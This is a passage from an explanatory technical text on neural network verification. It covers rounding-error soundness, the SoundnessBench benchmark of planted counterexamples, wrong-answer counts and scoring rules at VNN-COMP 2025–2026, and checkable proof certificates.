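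Another option is to require a margin larger than any possible rounding error. Evaluating the example takes four additions or subtractions, each off by at most 0.005, so a proof that the exact margin stays above about 0.02 would hold for every order of evaluation. (This ignores the much smaller errors in the products.) A verifier would have to compute this allowance for each network. Jia and Rinard warn that a fixed threshold gives no guarantee, because a network's scores can be scaled up or down arbitrarily. In a deep network, the allowance could also exceed the margins.

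Jia and Rinard suggest changing the network instead, so that its weights and activations are multiples of fixed steps. The program can then round each result to the nearest permitted value, which removes the numerical error if the steps are large enough. In 2020, they considered training and verifying such *quantized* networks relatively unexplored. Exact arithmetic with fractions would remove rounding, but both the verifier and the deployed network would have to use it, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offered it.

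### Testing verifiers with hidden counterexamples

Bugs in a verifier are hard to detect because the right answer to a difficult problem is usually unknown. If one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be right, or a counterexample may exist but be hard to find. At VNN-COMP 2023, no tool found a counterexample in a benchmark of vision transformers, and Marabou reported proofs for every property in it. The organisers later found these results unsound.

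Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. For each network, they generated 20 random inputs and randomly assigned each to one of two classes. For ten of these inputs, they also picked a random point near the edge of the surrounding ℓ∞ ball and trained the network to misclassify it. They planted no counterexamples for the other ten, so that developers could not assume every property was false.

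The training loss had two parts. One pushed each planted point just over the decision boundary, because a large error would be easy for an attack to find. The other used adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the ball correctly. New attacks tended to undo what the network had learned from earlier ones, so the training reused perturbations from the latest 300 rounds.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues then attacked the finished networks with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with other attacks. They kept only the planted counterexamples that all these attacks missed, which left 206 across 26 networks. The networks are small, with 10 to 75 input values, so that many verifiers can handle them.

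Any proof of one of these 206 properties is false. Three verifiers produced such proofs:

| Verifier | False proofs | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou did not support the vision transformers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because of the same bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for both. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so when neighbouring windows overlapped, it gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers fixed the bug using the test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's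 developers suspected a problem in how it worked with an external solver, but the cause remained unknown.

Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated programs. On the ordinary ReLU networks without average pooling, no verifier produced a false proof. This is reassuring, but a verifier also passes the test if it runs out of time, and each run had only 100 seconds.

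### Disputes at VNN-COMP

The competition organisers usually don't know the right answers. If two tools disagree, the rules require the one that reports a violation to supply a counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the other tool's "verified" result is wrong.

The penalty of 150 points for a wrong answer, against 10 points for a correct one, discourages guessing, because a guess raises a tool's expected score only if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance of being right. But a false proof goes unpenalized if no other tool finds a counterexample, so the official count of wrong answers can miss some.

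The 2025 competition showed that rounding affects the count as well. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting outputs within 10⁻⁶ of a violation. The table gives the number of wrong answers in the regular track, including reported violations without a valid counterexample:

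| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tools new in 2026 | | | 979 |
| Total | 62 | 495 | 1,135 |

Most of the wrong answers in 2025 came from SobolBox, which samples inputs instead of proving bounds. Its developer describes its positive verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". The tolerance added 433 wrong answers, and each tool lost exactly as many proofs as it gained wrong answers. Some of the lost proofs may have been correct, because a tolerance makes the property slightly harder to satisfy.

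Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported it still earns its points, but the organisers don't penalise another tool that reported a proof, so two opposite answers can both score.

Of the 1,135 wrong answers in 2026, 955 came from Agate, which its developer calls a work in progress. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances and gave one wrong answer. The error may have been an invalid or missing counterexample rather than a false proof.

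### Proofs that another program can check

A user who doesn't want to rely on the verifier can have it produce a *proof certificate*, a record that a separate and much simpler program can check. A counterexample is already a certificate, but to certify that none exists, the verifier has to record its whole search tree, with a proof for every leaf.

Beta-CROWN's multipliers work well as a certificate because a checker can use them regardless of how the verifier found them. In the two-neuron network, the certificate for the leaf with z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≥ 0 could be just β₁ = 1, from which a checker can recompute the bound of 0.75. The checker also has to confirm that the leaves cover the whole box. For a larger network, the certificate would also need the slopes α and a proof of every hidden neuron's range, which could make it very long.

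*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes similar checks for linear constraints, using exact fractions. Suppose a subproblem's constraints are Ax ≤ b. A certificate that the subproblem is empty contains non-negative multipliers λ with λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0. Adding the constraints with these weights gives 0 ≤ λᵀb, which is impossible. For the contradictory splits from earlier, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and −(x₁ + x₂) ≤ −1, multipliers of 1 and 1 give 0 ≤ −1. The paper also has rules for proving bounds, for splitting a problem and for merging the proofs of two branches into a fact about their parent.

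Marabou can already produce certificates. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), checking one mostly means going through the tree and computing weighted sums, and the user gets a warning if a leaf fails. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's own checker also uses floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) therefore rewrites the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves the new checker correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) considers this close to infeasible for a complete verifier.

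Certificates take up a lot of memory, and when producing them the verifier has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format doesn't support, as *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs by 37% to 82% and reduces checking time by 30% to 88%. An earlier version of the Imandra checker, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), has faster modes that accept parts of a proof without checking them. No method can keep every certificate short unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

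Certificates are still new for verifiers that combine branch and bound with bound propagation on GPUs. NeuralSAT's developers have published a paper on them, *Generating and checking DNN verification proofs*, but the description of α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition report doesn't mention certificates. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring certificates from every tool that reports a proof is a longer-term goal. Even an exact certificate would apply only to the network in real-number arithmetic, unless it also allowed for rounding in the deployed network.
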